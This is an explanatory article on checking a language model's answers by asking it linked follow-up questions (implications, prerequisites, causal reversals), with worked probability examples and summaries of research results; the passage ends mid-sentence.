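# Checking a language model's answer with related follow-up questions

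## What the check is and why agreement might indicate a correct answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer fluently whether or not they are right, and often nobody has the correct answer to compare with theirs. One way to check an answer in that case is to ask the same model further questions, whose answers depend on the first answer or follow from it, and see whether the replies are consistent, much as a lawyer does when cross-examining a witness.

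Suppose a user asks a model which day of the week Christmas falls on in 2026 (the target question), and the model answers "Friday" (the target answer). Christmas Eve is a day before Christmas and New Year's Day is exactly a week after it, so the user can ask two linked questions, one about which day 24 December 2026 falls on and one about 1 January 2027. The answers "Thursday" and "Friday" would fit the target answer. If the model says New Year's Day falls on a Saturday, at least one of its answers is wrong. The user can tell this without a calendar, but can't tell which answer is wrong.

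A linked question is a different question whose correct answer limits what the correct target answer can be, or the other way round. Replies agree when they can all be true together, but they may still be false. If a model answered Saturday, Saturday and Friday, its answers would agree, but all three would be wrong. The user can ask a linked question alone, in a fresh session that does not show the target question or answer, or in context, with some of that material included. In context, the model can count seven days forward from the incorrect "Saturday" and make a matching mistake.

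### Linked, repeated and reworded questions

Two simpler checks resemble this one. The first is resampling, which most papers call self-consistency. It means asking the same question several times in exactly the same words and measuring how often the answers match. The answers can differ because models pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

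Paraphrase checks ask the same question in different words. They measure one kind of stability, where stability means how little the target answer changes when the wording, the context or the route to the answer changes. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know*, asked ChatGPT who wrote the lyrics of the Indian patriotic song "Kadam Kadam Badhaye Ja". It answered Ravi Shankar Sharma to one wording and Pyarelal Santoshi to another, but the lyricist was Vanshidhar Shukla. When they changed only the owner's name, from Tom to Kanan, in a word problem about a restaurant's weekly takings, the answer changed from $240 to $108. The correct answer is $180. With both ChatGPT and GPT-4, this method detected wrong answers better than resampling did on five of six datasets. The exception for both models was SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems.

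Repeating or rewording a question doesn't change its correct answer, so the replies can be compared directly. A linked question has its own correct answer, so someone has to work out which reply would fit the model's original answer. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a system that reads a model's answer and explanation, writes yes-or-no follow-up questions, and pairs each with the reply to expect if the model is consistent. Linked questions can catch errors that repetition and rewording miss. For example, a model might give the same wrong weekday for Christmas under every wording but the right one for the following New Year's Day, even though the two always fall on the same weekday.

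In practice, a check can mix linked questions with repeats of the target question. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one model question another about its claims, on the idea that a wrong claim tends to clash with other things the same model generates. In their worked example, the model claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks for the name of Zeus's wife and whether Hera has anything to do with marriage. The model answers that Zeus's wife is Hera and that she is the goddess of marriage, which fits the claim. The contradiction appears only when the examiner asks directly, "Who is the Greek god of marriage?", and the model answers "Hymenaeus". That question repeats the target question, so the example relies more on repetition than on linked questions.

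Researchers went beyond resampling because it missed too many wrong answers. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the example of a model asked whether 3691 is a prime number. It is, but the model said no and kept saying no when asked again, offering 7 and 13 as divisors one time and 7 and 19 another. It answered correctly when the question was reworded as "Is the number 3691 prime?" Resampling can also cast doubt on a correct answer. In another example, ChatGPT answered a question about US senators correctly, then gave several wrong answers at a higher temperature. Zhang, Li and colleagues concluded that self-consistency is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for establishing that a statement is true.

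The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would get 50%. Resampling reached 65.9% on questions about primes and 56.1% on questions about senators, while comparing the answer with replies to ten rewordings of the question reached 99.4% and 99.7%. Those last two figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had written the wrong answers themselves and every number in the prime set was prime, so a model that called every number prime would have scored perfectly. On open questions, with answers that a model had generated and people had labelled by hand, comparing rewordings scored about seven points higher than resampling, with 81.3% against 74.2% on the HotpotQA dataset and 77.2% against 70.5% on Natural Questions.

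### Two meanings of "causally linked"

The phrase "causally linked questions" is ambiguous, which affects what a mismatch between answers proves. In one sense, the questions are about causally linked events in the world. For example, a glass bottle full of water cracks in the freezer because water expands as it freezes. Someone who doubts a model's answer about the bottle can ask whether ice takes up more room than the water it came from, or whether a half-empty bottle would be safer. The freezing causes the crack however the model reached its answer.

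The phrase can also describe steps of reasoning in which one answer becomes an input to the next question. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the question of which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital into three: which countries were the founding members, what their capitals are, and which capital is furthest north. The list of countries does not cause a city's location, but the last answer depends on that list. Using today's capitals, the answer is Berlin, slightly north of Amsterdam, if the model starts from the six countries that founded the European Economic Community in 1957. It is Copenhagen if the model starts from the twelve members in 1993, when the Union was established.

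Madhwal and colleagues checked their chains by hand to ensure that correct steps guarantee a correct final answer. If the chain and the direct question then give different answers, there is an error somewhere, provided the model read the question the same way both times. In the real world, causes seldom guarantee their effects. Glass bottles sometimes survive the freezer, for example, so a reply that fits poorly with the target answer may only make that answer less likely to be correct.

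### The assumption underneath

All these checks assume that correct answers vary less than wrong ones. The usual reason is that a question tends to have one right answer and many wrong ones. A model that learned the right answer in training gives it repeatedly. Otherwise, it makes plausible guesses that vary from one run to the next. The assumption can fail when a mistake is common in the training text, because the model can repeat that mistake as consistently as a fact.

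Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned the assumption into statements that a statistical test can reject. For each question they drew 30 answers from a model, five at each of six temperatures. They marked each answer right or wrong and scored the similarity of every pair from 0 to 1, mostly by the share of words the two had in common. The hypothesis then comes in three versions:

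| Version | Pairs that should be more similar | Pairs that should be less similar |
|---|---|---|
| Sim-Correct | a correct answer and another correct answer | a wrong answer and a correct answer |
| Sim-Separate | a correct answer and another correct answer | a wrong answer and another wrong answer |
| Sim-Any | a correct answer and any other answer | a wrong answer and any other answer |

If $\mu^C$ is the average similarity in the middle column and $\mu^I$ is the average in the right-hand column, each version is the claim that $\mu^C > \mu^I$. A one-sided t-test checks whether the data rule out the opposite, $\mu^C \le \mu^I$, at the 5% level. Xiao and colleagues ran the test on large groups of questions, then on progressively smaller ones down to single questions, and calculated the share of groups that passed. Only Sim-Any is directly useful without an answer key, because computing similarity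 for the other two requires knowing which answers are correct.

Their eight datasets covered question answering, summarisation and the translation of plain-English requests into database queries. Correct answers were more alike on average than wrong ones in every dataset, under all three versions. The effect was weaker for summaries, where two good answers can share few words. It was also weaker for a model that had received extra training on database queries, possibly because its wrong answers varied less. However, they compared it with a different model, so the extra training may not explain the difference. As a confidence score, an answer's average similarity to the others had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.85 on three datasets, compared with 0.62 to 0.75 for the probabilities the model assigned to its own words.

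Agreement can indicate correctness on average over thousands of questions but indicate the opposite for particular kinds of question. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers four newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, running as agents that take several actions to reach an answer. Models that took fewer different sequences of actions on the same input were right more often. But on the 36 hardest questions, where a user presumably most wants a check, the relation reversed for three of the four models.

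Xiao and colleagues compared repeated answers to one question, so applying their result to linked questions requires a further argument. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers one. A model may know a fact along with related facts, or it may have memorised the fact in isolation. It will usually answer questions about the related facts correctly in the first case, and less often in the second. Correct answers to those questions therefore make it more likely that the target answer belongs to a connected body of knowledge. However, the argument starts from a target answer already known to be correct, and the score built on it counts how often the related answers are correct, which requires verified answers to those questions. A user without an answer key can see only whether the model's answers agree.

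### What one follow-up question is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a single agreeing reply should change the estimate that the target answer is correct. Write $C$ for "the target answer is correct" and $A$ for "the linked reply agrees with it":

$$P(C \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(A \mid C)\,P(C) + P(A \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)}$$

Take a model that answers 70% of some type of question correctly, and suppose that the linked reply agrees for 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The figures are invented. Over 1,000 questions they give:

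| | Reply agrees | Reply disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target answer correct | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Target answer wrong | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

Of the 750 answers that pass, 630 are correct, so agreement raises the probability of correctness from 70% to 84%. Of the 250 that fail, 70 are correct, so disagreement lowers the probability from 70% to 28%. Disagreement is less common here and changes the probability three times as much.

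The same calculation is shorter in odds. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves that for any check that accepts or rejects an answer, acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by the acceptance rate for correct answers divided by the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Here the odds start at 7 to 3 and the multiplier is 90/40, or 2.25, so the odds become 5.25 to 1, which is 84% again. For disagreement the multiplier is 10/60. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, explain that doctors call this multiplier the likelihood ratio and use it to read diagnostic tests. According to *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, laboratory medicine commonly considers only tests with a ratio of 3 or more for a positive diagnosis, so the invented follow-up question, at 2.25, would fall short.

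The usefulness of the check depends on the gap between the two agreement rates. If wrong answers also agreed 90% of the time, the multiplier would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 70% whatever the reply. Models do produce stable wrong answers, which are incorrect answers that they give again when a question is repeated or reframed. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) found that, in a test on financial questions, 60% of wrong answers reached the consistency level at which agreement-based filters usually let an answer through. That test varied the question rather than asking linked ones, but if we use 60% instead of 40% as the agreement rate for wrong answers, agreement raises the estimate only to 78% and disagreement lowers it only to 37%.

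The gap can also shrink because correct answers fail the check. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) describes models that answer a multiple-choice question correctly, rewrite it so that "none of the above" becomes the right option, and then fail to choose that option. Suppose correct answers passed the original check only 70% of the time and wrong ones still passed 40% of the time. An answer that failed would then be correct with probability 54%, so discarding failed answers would remove slightly more correct answers than wrong ones.

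A user therefore learns little from a high rate of agreement without knowing how often wrong answers also agree, and measuring that requires a sample of questions with known answers. The model's accuracy before the check matters too. On harder questions, where the model is right 30% of the time, an answer that passes the check has only a 49% chance of being correct if 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones still pass. Further follow-up questions multiply the odds again only if, among correct answers and among wrong ones, each reply agrees or disagrees independently of the others.

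### How researchers measure a check

Most studies use the check to detect wrong answers and evaluate it on questions with known answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the check flags. In the table above, the check flags 250 answers, of which 180 are wrong, so precision is 72%. There are 300 wrong answers in all, so recall is 60%. Cohen and colleagues reported recall above 70% with precision above 80% for their cross-examinations. If the system abstains on every flagged answer, either by withholding it or by replying "I don't know", the user avoids 180 errors but loses 70 correct answers.

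Precision depends heavily on how often the model errs. If the rates stay at 90% and 40% but the model is wrong on only 10% of questions, precision drops to 40%, because there are now so many correct answers that they make up most of the flagged ones. On one of the datasets that Madhwal and colleagues used, error rates ranged from roughly 10% for the strongest models to roughly 90% for the weakest.

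AUROC avoids the problem because it always compares one correct answer with one wrong answer. If ties count as half, the AUROC of a check with only two outcomes is one half plus half the gap between the agreement rates for correct and wrong answers, or 0.75 in the example. Madhwal and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's direct answers with those it reached through a chain of smaller questions and found AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.81 across six datasets. By the same formula, these scores correspond to gaps of 30 to 62 percentage points.

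Calibration error measures whether a confidence score can be read as the percentage chance that an answer is correct, which AUROC does not measure. Researchers group the answers by score, compare each group's average score with the fraction of its answers that are correct, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight. In the example, a system that reported 84% after agreement and 28% after disagreement would have a calibration error of zero. If it reported 100% and 0%, the error would be 0.19, but the AUROC would still be 0.75. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports an error of 0.41 when using resampling as the confidence score for OpenAI's gpt-4.1, a model from 2025, on graduate-level science questions. On average, 89% of the model's 50 samples agreed on one answer, and that answer was correct 48% of the time.

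## Choosing the linked questions

A follow-up question is useful only if the model would often reply to it differently when the answer being checked is wrong than when it is right. Besides questions about causes and effects, researchers have used four main kinds.

### Four kinds of linked question

| Kind | Target question and answer | Linked question | What a wrong reply suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
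| Implication | When was Anya born? "12 May 1990" | In which year was Anya born? | If the years differ, at least one answer is wrong |
| Attribute | Which book covers this topic? (a title) | Who wrote that book? | The model may not know the book, or the book may not exist |
| Prerequisite | What is 3 × 3? "9" | What is 3 + 3? | The model may have memorised or guessed the target answer |
| Background fact | Do mountain peaks usually rise above the tree line? "Yes" | Do trees grow on mountains? | The model may know little about mountains |

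A linked question can give the strongest evidence when the original answer implies the answer to it. If Anya was born on 12 May 1990, she was born in 1990, so a user who knows that the year is wrong also knows that the date is wrong. If the year is right, the day could still be wrong. A user who doesn't know the year can only check whether the model's two answers match, and if they don't, the mistake may be in the linked reply. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports that a model trained on generated biographies may fail to give a person's birth year even when it gives the full birth date correctly. The biographies put the month and day before the year, and the model had to write those out before it could produce the year. A user can avoid some such false alarms by letting the model write out the relevant facts before it replies.

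Many everyday implications usually hold but have exceptions. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained models to check their own answers. In their example, a model wrongly names Toronto as the capital of Canada, and one of the follow-up questions is where the Canadian parliament would be if Toronto were the capital. Parliaments usually sit in capitals, but the Dutch parliament sits in The Hague though the capital is Amsterdam, so finding a parliament outside the named capital would not prove that the model named the wrong city.

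An attribute is a property of the thing that the answer names, such as the author of a book or the age of a building. If the thing clearly exists, a wrong attribute is only weak evidence that the target answer is wrong. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked which White House office building used to be the State, War, and Navy Building. It correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, but added that the building dated from 1952, although it was built between 1871 and 1888. The paper's detection method, CONFACTCHECK, flagged the whole answer because of the date. Attributes are more useful when the user doubts that the thing exists. A model that has invented a book has no author to recall, so it may well give a different name each time it is asked.

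Prerequisite questions test knowledge that a person would normally need to answer the target question. Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, base theirs on knowledge space theory, an account of human learning from the 1980s, which holds that nobody masters a concept without mastering the concepts it builds on. A model that gets 3 × 3 right and 3 + 3 wrong probably did not work out the multiplication, though it has not contradicted itself. People can show the same pattern because they slipped on the easy question or because the supposed prerequisite is harder than the target question. A model could fail for the same reasons, so one wrong reply to a prerequisite question is weak grounds for rejecting the target answer.

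Background facts have the loosest link to the target question. *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency* (Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues, 2022) separates facts that logically support an answer from facts that merely share a concept with it. For example, knowing that trees are far shorter than mountains would help someone work out that peaks rise above the tree line, but knowing that trees grow on mountains would not help much. A model that gets the second fact wrong could still be right about the peaks, so the mistake suggests only that the model knows the subject poorly.

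### Questions that come with an answer key

When the linked question asks about an implication, the two replies can contradict each other, so the user can spot a problem without knowing either correct answer. Questions about prerequisites and background facts rarely allow this. A model that gives 7 for 3 + 3 and 9 for 3 × 3 has made a mistake, but only someone who knows that 3 + 3 is 6 will notice.

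The most important choice in designing a check is whether to use an answer key for the linked questions. Marking the replies against a key measures whether the model knows the subject. Comparing the replies with each other measures whether they are consistent, and false replies can be consistent too. The key need not include the target answer, so marking against a key suits a new problem that depends on textbook material. If a reference work also covers the target question, the user can look up the answer.

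Sahu and colleagues built an early version of such a check. They took background facts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge that stores each fact as two concepts and a relation, such as (book, used for, school). For each question in a multiple-choice test of common sense, they found the concepts in the question and its answer options, and looked up the facts that directly connected them. They then used a template for each relation to turn the facts into yes-or-no questions, which were sometimes ungrammatical, such as "Are book used for school?"

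The correct reply to all of these questions was yes, and some of the smaller models had a strong tendency to say yes to everything. The researchers therefore paired each fact with a false one, made by replacing the second concept with a common word that ConceptNet did not link to the first in that way. They also put every question in several wordings, with several pairs of possible replies such as "yes" and "no" or "true" and "false", and took the reply to which the model gave the highest probability. The background score for a target question is

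$$S_B = \frac{\text{share of true facts accepted} + \text{share of false facts rejected}}{2}$$

A model that always says yes scores 0.5. To test whether the score was informative, Sahu and colleagues predicted that the model would answer the target question correctly whenever $S_B$ reached some threshold. They computed the average precision, which summarises, over all thresholds, how often the model was right when $S_B$ reached the threshold. They called this average precision the model's conceptual consistency.

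They tested ten models, the largest with 66 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Background knowledge predicted correct answers only moderately well. The predictions generally improved with model size, but not between 30 and 66 billion parameters. Part of that improvement may be an artefact, because even a useless score has an average precision roughly equal to the share of target questions the model gets right, and the larger models got more right. The models are long out of date, so the study matters now mainly for its design.

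More recent evidence comes from school mathematics. Cui and colleagues started from the New York State standards, in which experts list 480 concepts and their prerequisites. They used GPT-4.1-mini to match 4,118 questions to these concepts, and treated question A as a prerequisite of question B only if every concept in A was a prerequisite of some concept in B. They compared eight models with more than 18,000 students who had worked on the same set of questions. For each question that a model or student answered correctly, they calculated the share of its prerequisite questions that the same model or student also answered correctly. The table gives the results for the students and three of the models.

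| | All questions answered correctly | Average share of prerequisites correct, given a correct target answer | Correct target answers with every prerequisite correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 79.6% | 94.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 84.6% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 61.8% | 12.7% |

Cui and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the best model, Qwen3-Next-80B, scores well below the students. That score depends heavily on the number of prerequisites, which averaged 16 per question. A model that gets 92.5% of questions right, with errors scattered at random, would answer all 16 correctly only 29% of the time.

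The middle column is more useful for judging the check. Students who answered a question correctly got 94% of its prerequisites right, compared with 80% of questions overall. For Qwen3-Next-80B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two figures were almost the same. If the prerequisites were about as hard as the other questions, a correct answer from either model was almost no evidence that it would get the prerequisites right, and the prerequisites would be almost no evidence about the target answer either. The link was slightly stronger for the weaker Llama model. GPT-4.1-mini matched questions to concepts correctly for only 317 of the 400 questions that the researchers checked by hand. Such mistakes could hide a real link, but the pattern was much the same when the researchers used only those 317.

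### Questions without an answer key

In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues tried to detect invented references by asking the model who wrote them. They asked each of six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched the web for each exact title. Based on these searches, GPT-4 had invented 47% of its titles and the model behind ChatGPT had invented 60%.

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) compared asking a model directly whether a paper exists with asking it indirectly, through a question about who wrote the paper. They asked the indirect question in three separate sessions. The same model then estimated how much each pair of author lists overlapped, from 0 to 100%, and the average became the score. The idea comes from police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and ask what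 a suspect was holding rather than whether it was a gun. Several witnesses who saw nothing could easily all say yes to the question about the gun, but they are less likely to invent the same description.

With GPT-4, the indirect question, which asks who wrote the work, performed about as well as the best direct question (AUROC 0.878 versus 0.887). It did better than the direct questions with ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, but a direct question did better with the two smaller Llama 2 models. Combining direct and indirect questions gave the best result for every model. The indirect question failed when an invented title resembled a real one. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it gave a real book's authors, those of *Introduction to Operations Research*. The indirect question also failed on some real papers,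 because a model can have learned that a paper exists without learning who wrote it.

In effect, the method applied resampling to a linked question. It did not require the real authors' names or compare the replies with the target answer, which was only a title. Resampling a linked question has an advantage over repeating the target question, because a model can repeat an invented title word for word and still give inconsistent answers about who wrote it.

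Models still invent references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten commercial models and could not confirm between 11% (GPT-5-mini) and 57% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of their citations in three scholarly databases. Of the citations that a model gave in at least two of three repeats, 89% were real, as were 96% of those that three or more models gave. But searching a database is a more direct check, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) does this by retrieving the details of each reference and comparing them with an index of actual publications. It cites a scan that found 100 invented citations that expert reviewers had missed in 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Asking a model about a reference's authors is therefore mostly of historical interest, but the same idea can apply to things that no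 index covers.

CONFACTCHECK extends the approach to any factual text. It picks out names, dates and other key facts, and a small language model writes a question for each, with that fact as the intended answer. The model under test answers the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini judges whether each reply matches the original. If the text says that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006, and the model later gives the years as 1978, 1986 and 2022, the dates fail the check. A second step uses the probabilities of the five most likely words or word fragments at that point in the reply to flag facts that the model reproduced with little confidence. Many commercial models do not provide these probabilities.

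Gupta and colleagues scored the methods by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about the share of answers that are wrong. With two small open models, CONFACTCHECK scored 0.66 to 0.84 on three question-answering datasets, and the best version of SelfCheckGPT, a resampling method, scored 0.54 to 0.86. CONFACTCHECK scored higher in three of the six comparisons, lower in two and the same in one. It used an average of 3.8 model calls per answer, compared with 20 for SelfCheckGPT. On biographies, SelfCheckGPT scored higher with both models, at 0.92 and 0.90 against 0.86 and 0.85.

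These scores look better than they are because the models made so many mistakes. In a separate test with the smallest Phi-3 model, 69% of the answers on the HotpotQA dataset were wrong, so guessing would have scored about 0.69. CONFACTCHECK scored 0.74. It improved more on guessing on WebQA, where 49% of the answers were wrong and it scored 0.63 instead of about 0.49. Some of the performance also came from the confidence step. With Llama 3.1 8B on WebQA, the follow-up questions scored 0.56 alone and 0.66 with the confidence step, although this step added much less for the other model, Qwen2.5 7B.

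The choice of facts made surprisingly little difference. Using randomly chosen words instead of the names and dates changed the scores by no more than 0.02. This may be because short answers contain few words to choose from. In one dataset, the average answer produced fewer than three questions.

To create its yes-or-no questions, *Cross-Examiner* breaks the target question and the model's explanation into statements with a subject, a predicate and an object. It then looks for four patterns that are likely to make good questions. It prefers a chain, in which the object of a statement from the question is the subject of a statement from the explanation. For example, one question describes two guests at a charity dinner, one donating items for auction and the other handing out flyers, and asks who is giving. The model's explanation treats donating items as giving items, so the chain becomes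 a follow-up question about whether the donation implies that the guest is giving items. The expected reply is yes. If there is no chain, the system looks for two statements about the same answer option, then for single statements that mention an option. A language model writes the final question.

The expected reply has to fit the explanation, which is a problem when the explanation contradicts itself. In the charity example, the model's explanation described the donor as giving items, but its answer was the guest with the flyers. The system paired a second question, "Is donating items giving?", with an expected reply of no. Replying yes to both questions would be correct and consistent, but the second reply would still be marked wrong.

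Three human judges rated each question from 0 to 4. A question got one point for being coherent English, two if it was also a yes-or-no question, three if it could also reveal a contradiction and four if it also had the right expected reply. In 40 attempts, the best version of the system produced 18 questions that got full marks from at least two judges, and it failed to produce a usable question 12 times. A language model working by itself produced 23 questions with full marks in 60 attempts and failed only 4 times. Excluding failed attempts, 64% of the system's questions and 41% of the language model's got full marks. The system's higher failure rate is arguably worth accepting, because a program can discard failed attempts automatically, whereas a bad question may go unnoticed. But all of the questions came from just 20 explanations by one older model, and the researchers didn't measure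 how many wrong answers the questions exposed.

### What makes a good linked question

**The question is self-contained.** CONFACTCHECK sometimes produced questions like "Who was the building named after?", which has no clear answer in a fresh session. A model could reply with the namesake of some other building, and the mismatch would not show whether the target answer is right. Adding the missing detail can give away the answer, as in "Who was the Eisenhower Executive Office Building named after?"

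**A good linked question does not restate the target question.** When an answer consists of a single fact, a question about that fact is usually the target question in other words, so methods such as CONFACTCHECK are partly paraphrase checks in these cases. Rewording can still be useful. Altinisik and colleagues trained models to answer when their replies to checking questions were consistent and to abstain otherwise, using nine kinds of question one at a time. Rewording gave the best overall balance between avoiding wrong answers and keeping correct ones. With rewording, 89.9% of the answers the smaller of two models still gave were correct, and it kept 74.0% of the answers that had been correct before training. Implication questions made it more cautious, and the same figures were 92.5% and 69.1%. With the larger model, the difference nearly disappeared. Combining up to about four kinds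 of question improved the results, but adding more made them slightly worse. However, a model can repeat the same wrong answer for every rewording, and a linked question may still expose the error.

**It does not give away the answer.** "When and why was Toronto chosen as the capital of Canada?" could lead the model to accept the mistake and invent a history for it. Asking where parliament would be if Toronto were the capital has a similar flaw, since a model that knows the real capital could sensibly reply "Toronto". Altinisik and colleagues give both as examples, although their instructions for writing reworded questions forbid hints and assuming that the model's answer is right. Their results do not show clearly how much harm such questions do. With the larger model, asking where to find an official source for the answer gave the lowest share of correct answers (93.8%), while asking the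 model to justify its answer gave one of the highest (96.6%), though both questions assume that the answer is right. The researchers also discarded training examples in which the check reached the wrong verdict, so the comparison cannot show how often each kind of question misleads.

**The reply would probably change if the target answer were wrong.** One way to test this is to work out what reply would go with the most likely wrong answer. Ottawa and Toronto are both in Ontario, so asking which province contains Canada's capital would not catch a model that had confused them. Asking which river or lake the Canadian parliament building overlooks might, because the building stands above the Ottawa River and Toronto is on Lake Ontario. Open questions like this one are also harder to get right by chance. A model that replies to a yes-or-no question at random will agree with its target answer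 half the time, and a model that tends to say yes will agree even more often if the expected reply is yes. Including some yes-or-no questions for which the expected reply is no can reduce this problem.

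## Using questions about causes, effects and changed conditions

Causal claims lead to many related questions, because a claim about one change usually has implications for the opposite change and for later effects. For example, if more water on the ground means more tadpoles, then less water should mean fewer. If a model predicts more tadpoles in both cases, it has probably made a mistake.

### Opposite changes

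Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *WIQA*, collected about 40,000 "what if" questions about short passages that describe processes such as beach erosion. Each question supposes a change and asks whether it would lead to more of some outcome, less of it, or neither. Four questions in roughly this style show how the replies constrain each other:

| Suppose there is | Does this make the outcome more or less likely? | Correct replies | Every reply wrong | One reply wrong |
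|---|---|---|---|---|
| more water | tadpole numbers rise | more | less | more |
| less water | tadpole numbers rise | less | more | less |
| more water | tadpole numbers fall | less | more | less |
| less water | tadpole numbers fall | more | less | less |
| | **Do the replies agree?** | yes | yes | no |

The replies in the last column are inconsistent, because more water makes a rise more likely but less water makes a fall less likely. The replies in the column before it are all wrong, but they are consistent with each other because they all imply that water is bad for tadpoles.

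Replies that agree can all be wrong, because one mistaken belief can produce all of them. A model that has learned that water harms tadpoles, for example, will get all four questions wrong. If the model's mistakes were independent, agreement would be close to proof that the replies were right. Only two of the sixteen possible sets of replies agree, and a model that got each question right 90% of the time would get all four right 66% of the time and all four wrong only once in 10,000 attempts.

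Song, Son and Lee applied this kind of scoring to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025). They added copies of the WIQA questions with a word such as "more" changed to "less", and grouped questions about the same passage that differed by at most two words. They dropped questions whose answer was "no effect", then asked the model each remaining question separately, along with the passage. A group counted as consistent if the model got every question right or every question wrong. GPT-4o was consistent on 51.1% of the groups.

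That figure measures only whether a model's answers agree with each other. It combines the groups that the model got entirely right with those it got entirely wrong, so it doesn't show how likely consistent answers are to be correct. It may also count some answers as contradictory when they aren't. A question about more rain and one about more wind could fall into the same group, and a model can get one right and the other wrong without contradicting itself. Some questions were also confusing. If less water leads to a less intense water cycle, the correct reply to "how will less water affect a less intense water cycle?" is "more", and the researchers had to explain this in their instructions. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from misreading the questions.

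GPT-4o was also poor at detecting its own contradictions. When Song and colleagues gave the model its replies, it detected 39.2% of the inconsistent groups. A much smaller model they had trained for this task detected 54.8%.

### Chains of causes

In *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, Asai and Hajishirzi (2020) used two rules for questions about cause and effect. Reversing the change should reverse the answer, and if A leads to B and B leads to C, then A should lead to C. They tested RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, after training it on WIQA. Its answers broke the first rule in 13.9% of the relevant examples and the second in 10.0%. In one case, its answers implied that a person would hear less whether their ears were more protected or less protected.

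The researchers then trained the model on extra examples built from the two rules and penalised it for breaking them. This cut the overall rate of violations from 12.0% to 5.8%, but raised accuracy on the same questions only from 74.9% to 77.0%.

Both rules have exceptions. A drought and a flood could each kill tadpoles, so a model that predicts fewer tadpoles after either change may be right. A chain of reasonable steps can also link a cause to an effect it rarely produces. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which cold narrows the blood vessels, this raises blood pressure, higher blood pressure can cause a stroke, and a stroke can cause death. Very few people who get cold die of a stroke.

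### Larger sets of claims

Causal claims can also conflict in ways that comparing replies two at a time doesn't reveal. *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (Jahn and Janzing, 2026) gives an example with three quantities, A, B and C. All three are on the same scale, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. Suppose a model claims that raising A by one unit raises B and C by 0.5 each, and that raising B by one unit raises C by 0.5. Each claim on its own exactly explains the correlation between its two quantities.

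Together, the three claims imply a correlation of 0.625 between B and C, but the data show 0.5. A's total effect on C is 0.5, of which 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 passes through B, leaving a direct effect of 0.25. Because A raises both B and C, it adds 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 to their correlation, on top of the 0.5 from B's own effect on C. All three claims can be true only if some unmeasured factor happens to cancel the difference.

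Jahn and Janzing consider such coincidences implausible and turn this into a score. For each pair, let $u_{\text{alone}}$ be the part of the correlation that the claim about that pair leaves unexplained, and $u_{\text{together}}$ the part that all the claims together leave unexplained:

$$\text{compatibility} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \left(u_{\text{alone}}^2 - u_{\text{together}}^2\right)$$

In the example, the score is $0 - 0.125^2$, or about −0.016. A negative score is evidence of an error in the claims, but a positive score is inconclusive. When the researchers added larger errors to claims about simulated systems with known true effects, positive scores became less common.

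They then gave several language models the correlations among seven statistics about countries, including literacy, income, smoking and life expectancy, and asked the models to estimate the effects of these statistics on one another. More capable models tended to score higher, but many models had negative scores. Effects drawn at random had a positive score on average, so a positive score is only weak evidence in favour of a model's estimates. The researchers had no answer key for these claims, so this part of the study measured compatibility rather than correctness.

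A second version of the score needs no data and estimates how many yes-or-no claims about causes would have to change to remove all contradictions from the set. Only one set of claims from the language models needed no changes, and it linked every quantity to every other. A model can avoid contradicting itself by claiming that everything affects everything, so a user should also consider how much the claims rule out.

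### Changing a condition and changing it back

Another approach is to have the model change the target question itself. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, call their version double counterfactual consistency. A counterfactual question asks what would happen if some condition were different. In one of their examples, a small model called Phi-4 went through three steps:

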